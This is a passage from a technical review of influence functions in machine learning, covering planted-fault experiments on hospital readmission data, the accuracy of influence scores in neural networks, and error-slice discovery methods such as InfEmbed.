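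A tiny change in weight leaves the trees' questions the same, so LeafInfluence computes its derivative correctly. Removing a whole patient is a bigger change. An experiment on a dataset of US incomes compared LeafRefit's ranking with the ranking from actual retraining, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 1.00 for examples whose removal left the trees' questions unchanged and 0.10 for those whose removal changed them.

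Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, found that removing very few examples often alters the trees' questions, and that LeafInfluence approximates leave-one-out retraining poorly. But leave-one-out retraining was itself bad at choosing groups of influential examples. It reliably identified the single most influential example, yet removing its top two together affected the test loss less, on average, than removing the first alone. Methods that held the questions fixed chose better groups, apparently because they ignore accidental changes in the trees and favor training examples that resemble the test example. A mismatch is a fault in a group of records, so this result is somewhat reassuring for the 2018 experiment.

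### Patients in their forties

Sharchilev and colleagues trained on 20,000 hospital records and tested on another 81,766. Their training set was not balanced like the 2017 one, since only 10.7% of its patients came back. It included 1,853 patients aged 40 to 49, of whom 169 came back. The authors deleted 152 of those 169, which cut the readmission rate in this age group from 9.1% to 1.0% but the overall rate only to 10.0%. (The paper prints the remaining group as 17 of 1,601 patients. Its own totals imply 1,701.)

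This test differed from the one with the children because people in their forties still made up almost 9% of the training data after the deletion. It therefore tested whether the scores could be used to find a group that had misleading outcomes but was not scarce.

The authors split the training data into four groups by age and outcome, and sampled 100 patients from each, or the whole group if it was smaller. They then estimated each patient's influence on the average loss over all test patients in their forties. These are the group averages from the versions that follow every leaf:

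| Training patients | LeafRefit | LeafInfluence |
|---|---|---|
| In their forties, readmitted | 0.384, helpful | 0.511, helpful |
| In their forties, not readmitted | 0.146, harmful | 0.010, harmful |
| Other ages, readmitted | 0.124, harmful | 0.011, helpful |
| Other ages, not readmitted | 0.137, harmful | 0.001, harmful |

The paper gives no scale for these numbers, so they are mainly useful for comparing groups within a column. The readmitted patients in their forties stand out clearly under both methods and under the versions that need less computation. The authors had deleted patients of this kind, so someone using the scores would be right to collect more of them.

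The paper also concludes that removing patients in their forties who were not readmitted would help, but the evidence for this is weak. LeafRefit rates these patients as only slightly more harmful than patients of other ages who were not readmitted. It also rates readmitted patients of other ages as harmful, which LeafInfluence does not. With helpful scores counted as negative, the LeafRefit averages are higher than the LeafInfluence averages by almost the same amount, 0.13 to 0.14, in all four groups. Most of the apparent benefit of removing someone therefore looks like a constant offset between the methods, which is little evidence about the patients. LeafInfluence has no such offset, but its score for the patients to remove is about a fiftieth of its score for the readmitted ones. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages.

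A weak signal is to be expected here. Only 17 readmitted patients are left, so each of them matters a great deal, but the corresponding surplus of patients who weren't readmitted is spread over 1,684 people, none of whom matters much individually. Restoring the original rate by deletion alone would mean removing about 1,500 of them, and a ranking of individual patients isn't much help with that.

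### What a planted fault can prove

In both experiments the investigators had planted the mismatch and knew where to look. Koh and Liang started from a misclassified child. A developer with an unexplained failure would start from a list of errors, which would be long on these data because the model that Koh and colleagues trained in 2019 classified only 68.2% of test patients correctly. If children are as rare in the test set as in the original training set, fewer than one error in 250 could involve a child, and a developer who picked errors at random would probably never see one.

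Sharchilev and colleagues used their knowledge of the fault twice. They measured the loss only on test patients in their forties, and they divided the training patients by age and outcome, the same criteria they had used to choose which patients to delete. The data has 127 features, so they could have divided the patients in many other ways. The table shows that the scores can confirm a suspected problem with one age group, but it doesn't show that someone who didn't already suspect the problem would have found it using the scores.

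Anyone who already suspects that age is the problem can more easily tabulate the model's error rate by age, but neither paper reports such a table. In the 2017 experiment, it would have shown the errors among children, and a second table of training patients by age and outcome would have shown that three of the four children were readmitted. In the 2018 experiment, comparing predicted and actual readmission rates for each decade of age would very likely have shown that the model's predictions were too low for people in their forties. Reading the weights was a weak baseline for judging influence scores, because the weights summarise the whole model, while the scores had the advantage of being calculated for a specific child known to be misclassified.

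A table by age works only if somebody thinks to check age. Influence scores might therefore still be useful when nobody has thought of the right category, but neither experiment tested them in that situation.

The 2017 result also rests on one test child and one deletion, and Koh and Liang don't show how the ranking would vary for other children or other choices of whom to delete. The 2018 study is stronger in this respect because it averages over every test patient in the age group, probably more than 7,000. But neither study varied the size of the fault, so we don't know how small a mismatch the method can detect. Deleting 20 of 21 healthy children, or nine in ten readmitted patients in an age group, is drastic. Sharchilev and colleagues also give no scores for the undamaged training set, so their table has no baseline.

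Koh and Liang end their paper by asking how a group of patients from one hospital affects a model. They call this an open problem because influence functions assume that the model changes little. Later work by Koh and colleagues on removing groups partly answers this question, since influence functions still ranked groups well on these same records, but it did not repeat the mismatch experiment.

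### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. The closest is in *TREX*, where Brophy and Lowd (2020) planted a fault in the US income data. The training set had 395 people under 18, all earning $50,000 or less. Brophy and Lowd kept 98 of them and relabeled 83 as earning more, and the model then predicted high incomes for 17-year-olds in the test set.

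They explained one of these errors with a different method, which approximates the trees with a simpler model whose predictions are weighted sums over the training examples. A group of training examples very similar to the misclassified person strongly influenced the prediction, and it contained 97 of the 98 teenagers. The result is encouraging, but the design has the same weaknesses as the 2017 experiment, since the fault was planted and the only test case was chosen from the affected group. The fault also consisted mostly of false labels, whereas in the two hospital experiments, accurate records were deleted.

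Speed is an obstacle to repeating the 2018 experiment on a larger scale. Sharchilev and colleagues reported that their methods ran much faster than retraining, but Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd found the opposite. On 30,000 credit records, LeafInfluence took about nine hours to score every training example against one test example, while retraining without each example in turn took less than an hour. Neither LeafInfluence nor LeafRefit was practical on the full set of hospital records. Their own method, BoostIn, adds up a training example's effect in each leaf it shares with the test example and ignores the knock-on effects on other training examples. It took about a fifth of a second on the credit data and could handle the full set of hospital records, although they did not use it to look for a mismatch there.

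The hospital records also contain differences between groups that nobody introduced deliberately. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) trains models on patients from 20 admission sources, such as referrals by a doctor, and tests them on patients admitted through the emergency room. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses a similar split, in which 51% of the non-emergency patients and 44% of the emergency patients were readmitted. Neither paper uses influence functions, but a split like this would test them more fairly, particularly if the analyst did not know which patients the developers had left out of the training data.

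### Problems with the records

The dataset is still widely used. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) calls it a de facto benchmark for predicting readmission in diabetes. But several of its quirks affect what the two experiments can show.

Each row is a hospital stay, so one patient can have several rows. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) counts 101,766 stays by 71,518 patients and keeps only one stay per patient. The training and test sets of Sharchilev and colleagues add up to exactly 101,766, so they must have included the repeat stays. Unless they put all of each patient's stays in the same set, some test patients had other stays in the training data, and those could rank as influential for reasons unrelated to any mismatch. Koh and Liang describe their rows as patients but don't say whether they removed repeat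 stays, so two or more of the four children they count could be the same child.

*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) excludes stays that ended in death or a transfer to a hospice, because those patients could not have been readmitted. Sharchilev and colleagues used every row, so their data label these patients as not readmitted, the same as patients who recovered. A model trained on such records can learn that some of the sickest patients are at low risk. Neither experiment was designed to find this fault in the data.

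Studies also define readmission differently. Koh and Liang used a 30-day limit, while *Model-based metrics* (2021) counts a return at any time. It also excludes everyone under 18, including the group on which the 2017 experiment depended. The 2025 study of emergency admissions describes its label as 30-day readmission, but it counts 35,880 readmitted patients, more than three times as many as the whole dataset should contain at the 30-day rate. Its figures fit readmission at any time much better.

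Important information is also missing from many rows. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), 97% have no body weight and 49% don't give the admitting doctor's specialty. These gaps may partly explain why the records predict readmission poorly. The logistic regression in the 2026 calibration study had an AUROC of only 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Many of a model's errors on these patients will therefore not come from any particular fault in the training data, but an influence ranking will still put some training patients at the top for every error.

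## How accurate are the scores in neural networks?

Neural networks violate the influence formula's assumptions because their loss has many low points and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Researchers usually test the scores by removing training examples, retraining, and comparing the measured changes in test loss with the predicted ones. In large networks, the measured and predicted changes often disagree, and researchers dispute whether the scores or the test is at fault.

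### The 2017 check

Koh and Liang ran this comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They began with a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores, removed each in turn and retrained the model. The predicted and measured changes matched closely.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tests the scores on a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST images. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its loss curved downward in some directions, which breaks the formula's assumptions. For the 100 training images with the largest scores, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in test loss was still 0.86.

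According to an appendix to the paper, stopping training early does not necessarily change how the training examples rank. When a network that has not finished training is retrained without one example, its parameters change partly because it continues to learn from the data as a whole and partly because the example is missing. If the network is close to a minimum, the continued learning shifts the parameters by about the same amount whichever example is missing, so it changes every measured effect equally and preserves their order.

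However, the test conditions were favourable. Koh and Liang retrained from the parameters they already had, which keeps the new network close to the old one. They also looked only at the training images with the largest scores, where a real effect is easiest to distinguish from noise.

### Larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this result holds more widely. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species. A network for this task is small enough to invert the Hessian exactly, so errors in the inversion can't explain any disagreement between the scores and retraining.

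The scores were much more accurate in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, their rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the scores were considerably less accurate in a network eight layers deep than in shallow ones. Basu and colleagues attribute the errors partly to curvature, which increased with depth and may make the formula's linear extrapolation less accurate.

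They then tried standard image networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. For each network they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest scores, and retrained from the existing parameters. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
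|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, as in 2017 | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement falls from the small networks at the top of the table to the deep ones at the bottom. Without it, the CIFAR-10 results follow no clear pattern, and agreement is higher for three networks. Each number comes from one test image, so small differences between cells mean little. When Basu and colleagues tried several test images on the small MNIST network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92.

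Some of their results are encouraging for tracing errors. With weight decay, the scores agreed with retraining better for the test image with the highest loss than for one with a typical loss in nine of eleven comparisons, and a model's errors are the cases with high loss. In the small network, the top-ranked scores also agreed with retraining much better than lower scores did, and someone tracing an error reads only the top of the ranking.

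The worst results came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, where the correlation was below 0.15 for two random test images. But the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer without removing anything, the loss on one of the two images fell by 0.68, a change that can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

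### A dispute about the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They suggest that the earlier trend came from too few repetitions. However, they retrained and scored only the last layer of each network. With the other layers fixed, that layer is a logistic regression, so their experiment could have hidden any loss of accuracy caused by depth.

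The results on larger networks are close to the original ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for the smallest network and fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

Epifano and colleagues attribute this to the way researchers check the scores. The test loss fluctuated while they retrained an MNIST network from its existing parameters, which suggests that the network was leaving the minimum where it started. The measured change would then include movement unrelated to the missing example. They also note that one MNIST image carries less than 0.002% of the total training weight, so its true effect is tiny.

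They conclude that the low correlations are not evidence that the scores are wrong. This is fair, but if retraining is an unreliable test, the high correlations are also weaker evidence that the scores are right.

### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues divide the disagreement into five parts.

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the existing parameters. A network trained from scratch may end in a different minimum, but the formula describes only how the present minimum moves.
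2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which is equivalent to penalising the parameters for moving away from their present values. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. The non-convergence gap arises when the original training stopped early. Retraining then continues to improve the network in general, and this can outweigh the effect of the removal.
4. Linearisation error comes from extrapolating in a straight line from a tiny change in weight to a complete removal.
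5. Solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian, for example with too few steps of LiSSA.

Bae and colleagues measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs. All five parts were small for logistic regression. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement, while the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. More weight decay reduced every part. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

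Basu and colleagues found little difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the existing parameters. Bae and colleagues argue that earlier tests used strong weight decay or unusually long training, which shrink the warm-start and non-convergence gaps but don't reflect how people normally train networks.

### The quantity that the scores approximate

If the formula and its solution introduce little error, the scores must be a good estimate of something other than the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues call this other quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that result from making the network worse on one training example while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their original values.

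Let θˢ be the trained parameters, which need not be at a minimum, and let *f*(θ, *x*) be the network's output for an input *x*. The PBRF for removing example *z* is the θ that minimises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *D*(*f*(θ, *x*ᵢ), *f*(θˢ, *x*ᵢ)) − (1/*n*) *L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The function *D* is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far an output has moved. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the output *y*, and *y*ˢ is the old output, then

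*D*(*y*, *y*ˢ) = ℓ(*y*) − ℓ(*y*ˢ) − ∇ℓ(*y*ˢ)ᵀ(*y* − *y*ˢ).

This is the gap between the actual loss at the new output and a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For a classifier, minimising it is equivalent to training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. If the network gave a patient a 30% risk of readmission, the training target for that patient is 30%, whether or not the patient was readmitted. The term −(1/*n*)*L*(*z*, θ) rewards a higher loss on the example being removed, and the last term, in which λ is the damping, penalises large changes to the parameters.

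The influence formula follows in one step. At θˢ no output or parameter has moved, so the divergence and the damping term both have a gradient of zero, even if training stopped early. For a small move Δ away from θˢ, the pull from *z* must balance the resistance from the other terms:

(*G* + λ*I*)Δ ≈ (1/*n*)∇*L*(*z*, θˢ).

Here *G* is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the substitute for the Hessian described earlier, and *I* is the identity matrix. Solving for Δ gives the usual influence on the parameters, with *G* + λ*I* in place of the Hessian.

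For a fully trained logistic regression without damping or a penalty on large weights, the PBRF gives exactly the same parameters as retraining. At the minimum, the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes have the same total along every feature, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. In a neural network the two can be far apart. Bae and colleagues removed random training images from MNIST networks and compared the predicted change in test loss with three measured ones. These are the rank correlations:

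| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores agree with the results of retraining from scratch no better than chance, partly because the experiments removed random images, while Koh and Liang, like Basu and colleagues, removed the images with the largest scores. With only 20 removals per network, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.4 or −0.4.

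The high correlations in the last column are less surprising than they look, because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF so that the influence formula would be its linear approximation. The correlations show that this approximation is good, but not that the PBRF measures what someone investigating an error wants to know.

The PBRF is useful for some purposes. If a network wrongly predicts that a patient will return to hospital, the PBRF identifies the training patients on whom this particular network's prediction depends. That is a reasonable way to choose which records to read, and Bae and colleagues show that it also works for finding mislabelled examples.

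A hospital that wants to fix an error will collect new data and train a new network, probably from scratch, and needs to know whether the error will disappear. The PBRF doesn't measure this, because it holds the other predictions in place. New training would let them all change, and the new network might make the same mistake because of different patients in its training data.

### Removing a whole group

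A domain mismatch usually involves many records, so the effect of removing them together generally matters more than the effect of removing one. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores. As described earlier, in logistic regression these sums rank groups almost correctly but tend to underestimate the effect of removing them. Koh and colleagues found the same pattern in naturally occurring groups, such as all the sentence pairs written by one crowdworker for a language task. The rankings were more accurate when the penalty on large weights was stronger.

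Understatement matters because a group of training examples can be important even if none of its members is. For example, several hundred similar patients may each get a low score, and the sum of those scores would still understate their combined influence. Someone who reads only the top of the ranking may never see the group.

The understatement is greatest for scarce subgroups, so an analyst who compares the summed scores of several subgroups may rank a scarce one too low.

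Harmful groups, the exception noted earlier, matter most for tracing errors. Their summed scores may exaggerate how much the test loss would fall without them. Koh and colleagues did not see this problem when they predicted the change in the model's raw output, before it is converted into a probability. An analyst comparing harmful groups could use that output instead of the loss.

These results come from logistic regression. Bae et al. found that in a neural network, linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the training data, and the warm-start gap also grew. Basu et al. and Epifano et al. still suggest testing groups in large networks, because the effect of removing a group is easier to measure than that of removing one example.

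### Two training runs, two rankings

A neural network's parameters start at random values, and the training algorithm usually processes the examples in a random order. Two runs on the same data therefore give different networks, which may make different errors and have different influence rankings.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each trained network as one draw from a distribution of possible networks. Removing a training example changes that distribution, and the paper argues that attribution methods should predict this change instead of the result of a single run.

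Researchers tested influence estimates on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They estimated how removing each of several training examples would change one prediction, then retrained the network without each example in turn. In individual runs, the correlation between estimated and actual predictions was close to zero. When they averaged over hundreds of runs with different random seeds, it approached 90%. Removing an example did change the prediction, but by much less than the random differences between runs.

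This result could also explain the poor correlations in the earlier studies, which mostly compared individual runs. However, the 90% figure may not apply to influence scores, because the estimates came from unrolled differentiation, a different method that takes more computation than influence functions.

Averaging predictions across training runs can also hide a training point's effect. In an artificial example, removing one point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by their effect on the average output and, separately, by their effect on the output's variance. Only 11% of the subsets in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, about what would be expected by chance. An error that appears in only some runs may therefore have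 different sources from one that appears in every run. A developer can tell which kind it is by training the network a few times before tracing it.

A single ranking can be sensitive to the order of the training data. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained an MNIST network twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One image received a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second.

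Their solution is to treat influence as a statistical test. Suppose someone sees a result from a trained network, such as its loss on a test example, and must guess whether a certain group of examples was in the training data. The easier the guess, the more influential the group. Let α be the rate of wrong guesses when the group was included and β the rate when it was left out. The score is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

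where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the guesses are no better than a coin toss, μ is 0. If they are wrong 16% of the time in both cases, μ is about 2.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the F-INE algorithm estimates it from one. After each pass through the data, it compares the test example's gradient with the average gradients of two batches, one that includes the group and one that does not. Over 100 passes this produces two sets of numbers, and μ depends on how well they can be told apart. To remove trends common to all training, the algorithm subtracts the same measurement taken on a second network.

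Panda and colleagues gave 20% of MNIST images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. On average, their method found 3.8% more of the wrong labels than influence functions did, and on CIFAR-10 it found 14% more. In a language model trained with three different seeds, its scores varied 64% less between runs than those of LESS, a method that compares gradients. But a method could give the same wrong ranking every time, so this consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate. They did not compare their scores with the results of removing examples and retraining.

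The scores can also vary by chance, because many implementations save time by estimating the Hessian from a small random sample of the training data, and different samples give different scores. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, chose the sample using the network's predicted probabilities instead. On a task that involved removing one category of CIFAR-10 images, 900 examples chosen this way worked as well as 1,300 chosen at random.

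### More accurate estimators

Hong and colleagues found that better approximations of the Hessian improve the scores. However, these approximations reduce only the solver error. Unrolled differentiation avoids more of the formula's assumptions because it follows the actual training run. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, it tends to do better than influence functions in experiments.

The method keeps a running estimate *r* of how the parameters would differ if example *z* were missing. It starts at zero and changes with every training step:

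*r* ← (*I* − η*H*ₜ)*r* + (η/*B*)∇*L*(*z*, θₜ),

where η is the step size, *B* is the number of examples in a batch, and *H*ₜ is the Hessian for the current batch. The gradient term applies only when *z* is in the batch. An example that the network saw early can therefore have a different effect from one it saw late, which the ordinary formula cannot represent.

If training continues until the parameters settle, *r* settles too. On average, *z* is in a fraction *B*/*n* of the batches, so *r* stops changing when *Hr* = (1/*n*)∇*L*(*z*), which is the influence formula again. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for networks whose loss has many minima, provided that training converges to one of them and meets some technical conditions. In their concrete network, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training. Influence functions therefore approximate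 unrolled differentiation with less computation, and the approximation is better for a network that has trained for long enough than for one that stopped early.

The main obstacle to using unrolled differentiation is the amount of computation it takes. The update requires a Hessian product at every training step, and each training example needs its own *r*. That is manageable for a small network but not for a large one with millions of examples. The agreement of nearly 90% with averaged retraining was measured on a small network and a small dataset, so it gives little idea of how closely the scores would match retraining for a large image classifier.

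### How much accuracy a diagnosis needs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that fast Hessian approximations often get the sizes of the scores wrong by a large factor, even when the ranking is good. These errors matter less for a diagnosis, which depends more on the order of the scores than on their sizes, as the example of the four children showed.

The scores do need to rank the most influential examples correctly, and a moderate correlation with the true effects is less useful for this than it sounds. Suppose a hospital ranks 20,000 training patients by score and reads the records of the top 100, and that both the scores and the true effects follow a bell curve. About half of those patients would be among the 100 with the largest true effects if the correlation were 0.9, but only about four would be if it were 0.3. Real effects can be much more uneven than this, which makes the most influential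 patients easier to find. The four children in the 2017 experiment had at least 30 times as much influence as anyone else, so even rough scores would have picked them out.

Scores that correlate only weakly with true effects can still be useful for a large group. Suppose the true effects of 100 patients from one clinic are, on average, one standard deviation more harmful than everyone else's. If the correlation between scores and true effects is 0.3, these patients' scores would be only 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, too little to notice in any one patient. But the average of 100 scores varies by only about 0.1 standard deviations, so comparing clinics would reveal the difference. The average of four scores varies by about 0.5 standard deviations, which would hide it. Detecting a small subgroup therefore requires either much more accurate scores or a much stronger effect.

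Averaging helps only if the errors in the scores are independent. Damping, for example, can shrink the scores of every member of a scarce subgroup, and averaging will not correct this. Removing a suspected group and retraining with several seeds would reveal such an error.

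## How can many errors be traced to a common cause?

An influence ranking for a single error can reflect chance more than any fault in the training data. Researchers therefore add up the influence scores for many errors. This works only if the errors share a cause, so researchers first need a way to group the errors.

### Why one error is weak evidence

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the effect of removing one training image with the random differences between training runs. They trained small networks on 150 handwritten digits, removed each digit in turn, and repeated the training from ten random starting points. For each of the 135,000 pairs of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing such a large average effect if the true effect were zero. The average p-value was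 0.33, and on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs it was 0.69, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. A few pairs did show a consistent effect, and the researchers advise trusting influence scores only for pairs like these. In a realistic dataset, each image would make up a far smaller share of the training data, so its effect on one error would normally be even harder to detect.

A fault that affects many training records should push many errors in the same direction, while accidental effects partly cancel when influence scores are summed over the errors. The sum takes little computation, because one can add the errors' gradients first and then compute only one product with the inverse Hessian. Summing doesn't remove the randomness of the training run, though, since all the errors come from the same network.

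Adding up a training record's influence on unrelated errors can also hide their causes. Suppose a hospital's model raises false alarms for nursing-home patients and misses readmissions among heart patients. The training record of a nursing-home patient with heart disease who was readmitted may worsen the first group of errors and reduce the second. Its total influence could be close to zero even though it matters to both. The number of errors is a poor guide to the number of faults, too. *CAFD* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, notes that one fault can cause many failures.

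### Grouping errors by the training data behind them

A slice is a group of test examples on which a model does badly. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard way to find slices in medical imaging is to compare accuracy across recorded categories. This method can't find a problem that depends on something nobody recorded.

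Slice discovery methods work without such records. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes their usual steps: convert each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, sometimes shorten the list, cluster the inputs with similar embeddings, and rank the clusters by accuracy. The embedding usually captures what an input looks like. Domino, a leading method, takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. But two images can look alike and be misclassified for different reasons.

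*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups test examples that depend on the same training data. Its method, InfEmbed, starts from a list of every training example's influence on a test example *z*, called the influence explanation *E*(*z*). A group, or slice, is coherent if its members have similar influence explanations, and the paper treats errors in such a slice as "wrong for the same reason".

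With 20,000 training patients, each list has 20,000 entries, too many to cluster easily. InfEmbed shortens it using the low-rank approximation that Schioppa and colleagues developed, *H*⁻¹ ≈ *M*λ⁻¹*M*ᵀ. The columns of *M* are the directions kept, and λ holds the curvature along each. The influence embedding of an example is

μ(*z*) = λ^(−1/2) *M*ᵀ ∇*L*(*z*).

The dot product of a training example's embedding and a test example's embedding is ∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *M*λ⁻¹*M*ᵀ ∇*L*(*z*_test), which is the approximate influence apart from the factor 1/*n*. The embeddings in the experiments had 100 entries.

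Test examples with similar embeddings must also have similar influence explanations. The influence of a training example *z* on two test examples differs by μ(*z*) · (μ₁ − μ₂), which can't exceed the length of μ(*z*) times the distance between μ₁ and μ₂. Squaring this and adding it up over the training set gives

‖*E*₁ − *E*₂‖² ≤ *C* ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²,

where *C* is the sum of the squared lengths of the training embeddings. The guarantee works in one direction only, so InfEmbed may still separate two errors that have similar explanations.

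The clustering uses k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. It runs on all the test examples, including those the model classified correctly. For each slice with low accuracy, InfEmbed adds up its members' embeddings and takes the dot product of the total with each training example's embedding. The training examples with the most negative results are the most harmful to the slice as a whole, and the paper calls them the slice's opponents.

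Choosing the number of clusters in advance is difficult, so users of a variant called InfEmbed-Rule instead set a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, such as 40% and 25 examples. The method returns any group that meets both criteria without splitting it further, however large it is. It discards groups that are too small and splits the rest into smaller ones (three at a time in the experiments), repeating the process until none are left.

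### What puts two errors in the same slice

The embedding is easiest to interpret if only the network's last layer counts. Let *y* be a list with 1 for the true category and 0 for the others, *p* the list of predicted probabilities, and *x* the input to the last layer. Leaving out the Hessian, the product of two examples' gradients is

(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′) × (*x* · *x*′).

Suppose the model confidently mistakes a sidewinder, a kind of rattlesnake, for a horned viper. Then *y* − *p* is +1 for sidewinder and −1 for horned viper. The first factor is 2 for a pair of such errors, −2 if one of the pair is the opposite mistake, and 0 if one is a mistake between two other categories. InfEmbed therefore tends to group errors that have the same true and predicted labels, if the network represents the images similarly.

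Opponents will often be ordinary, correctly labelled examples of the category that the model wrongly chose. For example, if a training image shows a horned viper that the model isn't sure about, the first factor of the same product is negative when the image is paired with the sidewinder errors. If the network also represents the two snakes similarly, learning from the viper image makes the errors worse.

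K-means can separate errors from correct predictions even when the errors have little else in common, because the embedding uses the true labels. Finding a slice with low accuracy is therefore not very informative. The slice's members also need to share something that someone could recognise in new cases before knowing the true label.

### Benchmark results

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues tested InfEmbed on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 models with planted faults. Each fault is a scarce subgroup, a spurious correlation or a set of wrong labels. The measure is precision at 10, the share of the ten test examples ranked highest in a discovered slice that belong to the slice where the fault was planted. In each cell, InfEmbed comes first and Domino second:

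| Data | Scarce subgroup | Spurious correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.67, 0.60 |
| Medical images | 0.57, 0.39 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.58 |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.81, 0.90 |

InfEmbed did better in every setting except wrong labels in EEG recordings. Its largest lead was on scarce subgroups in natural images, which is encouraging for finding this form of domain mismatch. But precision at 10 can be perfect even if the method misses most of the affected examples. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers rarely report recall, the share of affected examples found, because a method may split or merge the true slices, and recall then depends on how one matches the method's slices to the true ones.

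The second benchmark, SpotCheck, uses a model that must decide whether synthetic images contain a square. The images vary in features such as background and colour, and the model has known blind spots. On a version with some of the features, InfEmbed found 91% of the blind spots, compared with 85% for a method called PlaneSpot and 64% for another called Domino. However, 15% of the blind spots InfEmbed reported were false, compared with 7% for each of the other two.

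Nobody appears to have published an independent test of InfEmbed. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes it but omits it from a comparison on 886 dcbench settings. Two other recent comparisons, *GH-ESD* and *CB-SLICE* (2026), also omit it. Yu and colleagues' method looks for test examples that have a high loss and are close neighbours in CLIP's embedding. Its precision at 10 was 61% for scarce subgroups, 47% for spurious correlations and 61% for wrong labels, well above Domino's in each case.

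These figures can't be compared directly with InfEmbed's, because the two papers report different results for Domino. On natural images with scarce subgroups, Domino scored 40% in the InfEmbed paper and 53% in the later one, which counted only the worst slice for each model. PlaneSpot easily beat Domino on SpotCheck but did far worse than Domino on dcbench, scoring 18% on scarce subgroups. A method's rank therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and InfEmbed's lead in its own paper is only moderate evidence that it would find more faults elsewhere.

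### Slices in real photographs and news

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues also applied InfEmbed-Rule to ImageNet, using a standard network with about 70% accuracy. The method returned 25 slices containing 954 images, and the network classified 34.9% of these images correctly. One slice consisted mostly of sidewinders that the network had often mistaken for horned vipers, and its strongest opponents were horned vipers. In another slice, border collies were the opponents of two other dog breeds.

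The most surprising slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The opponents came from several categories, but all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Clustering by true category would have separated the snakes from the clocks. The resemblance plausibly explains the errors, but nobody tested this by removing images of clock hands and retraining.

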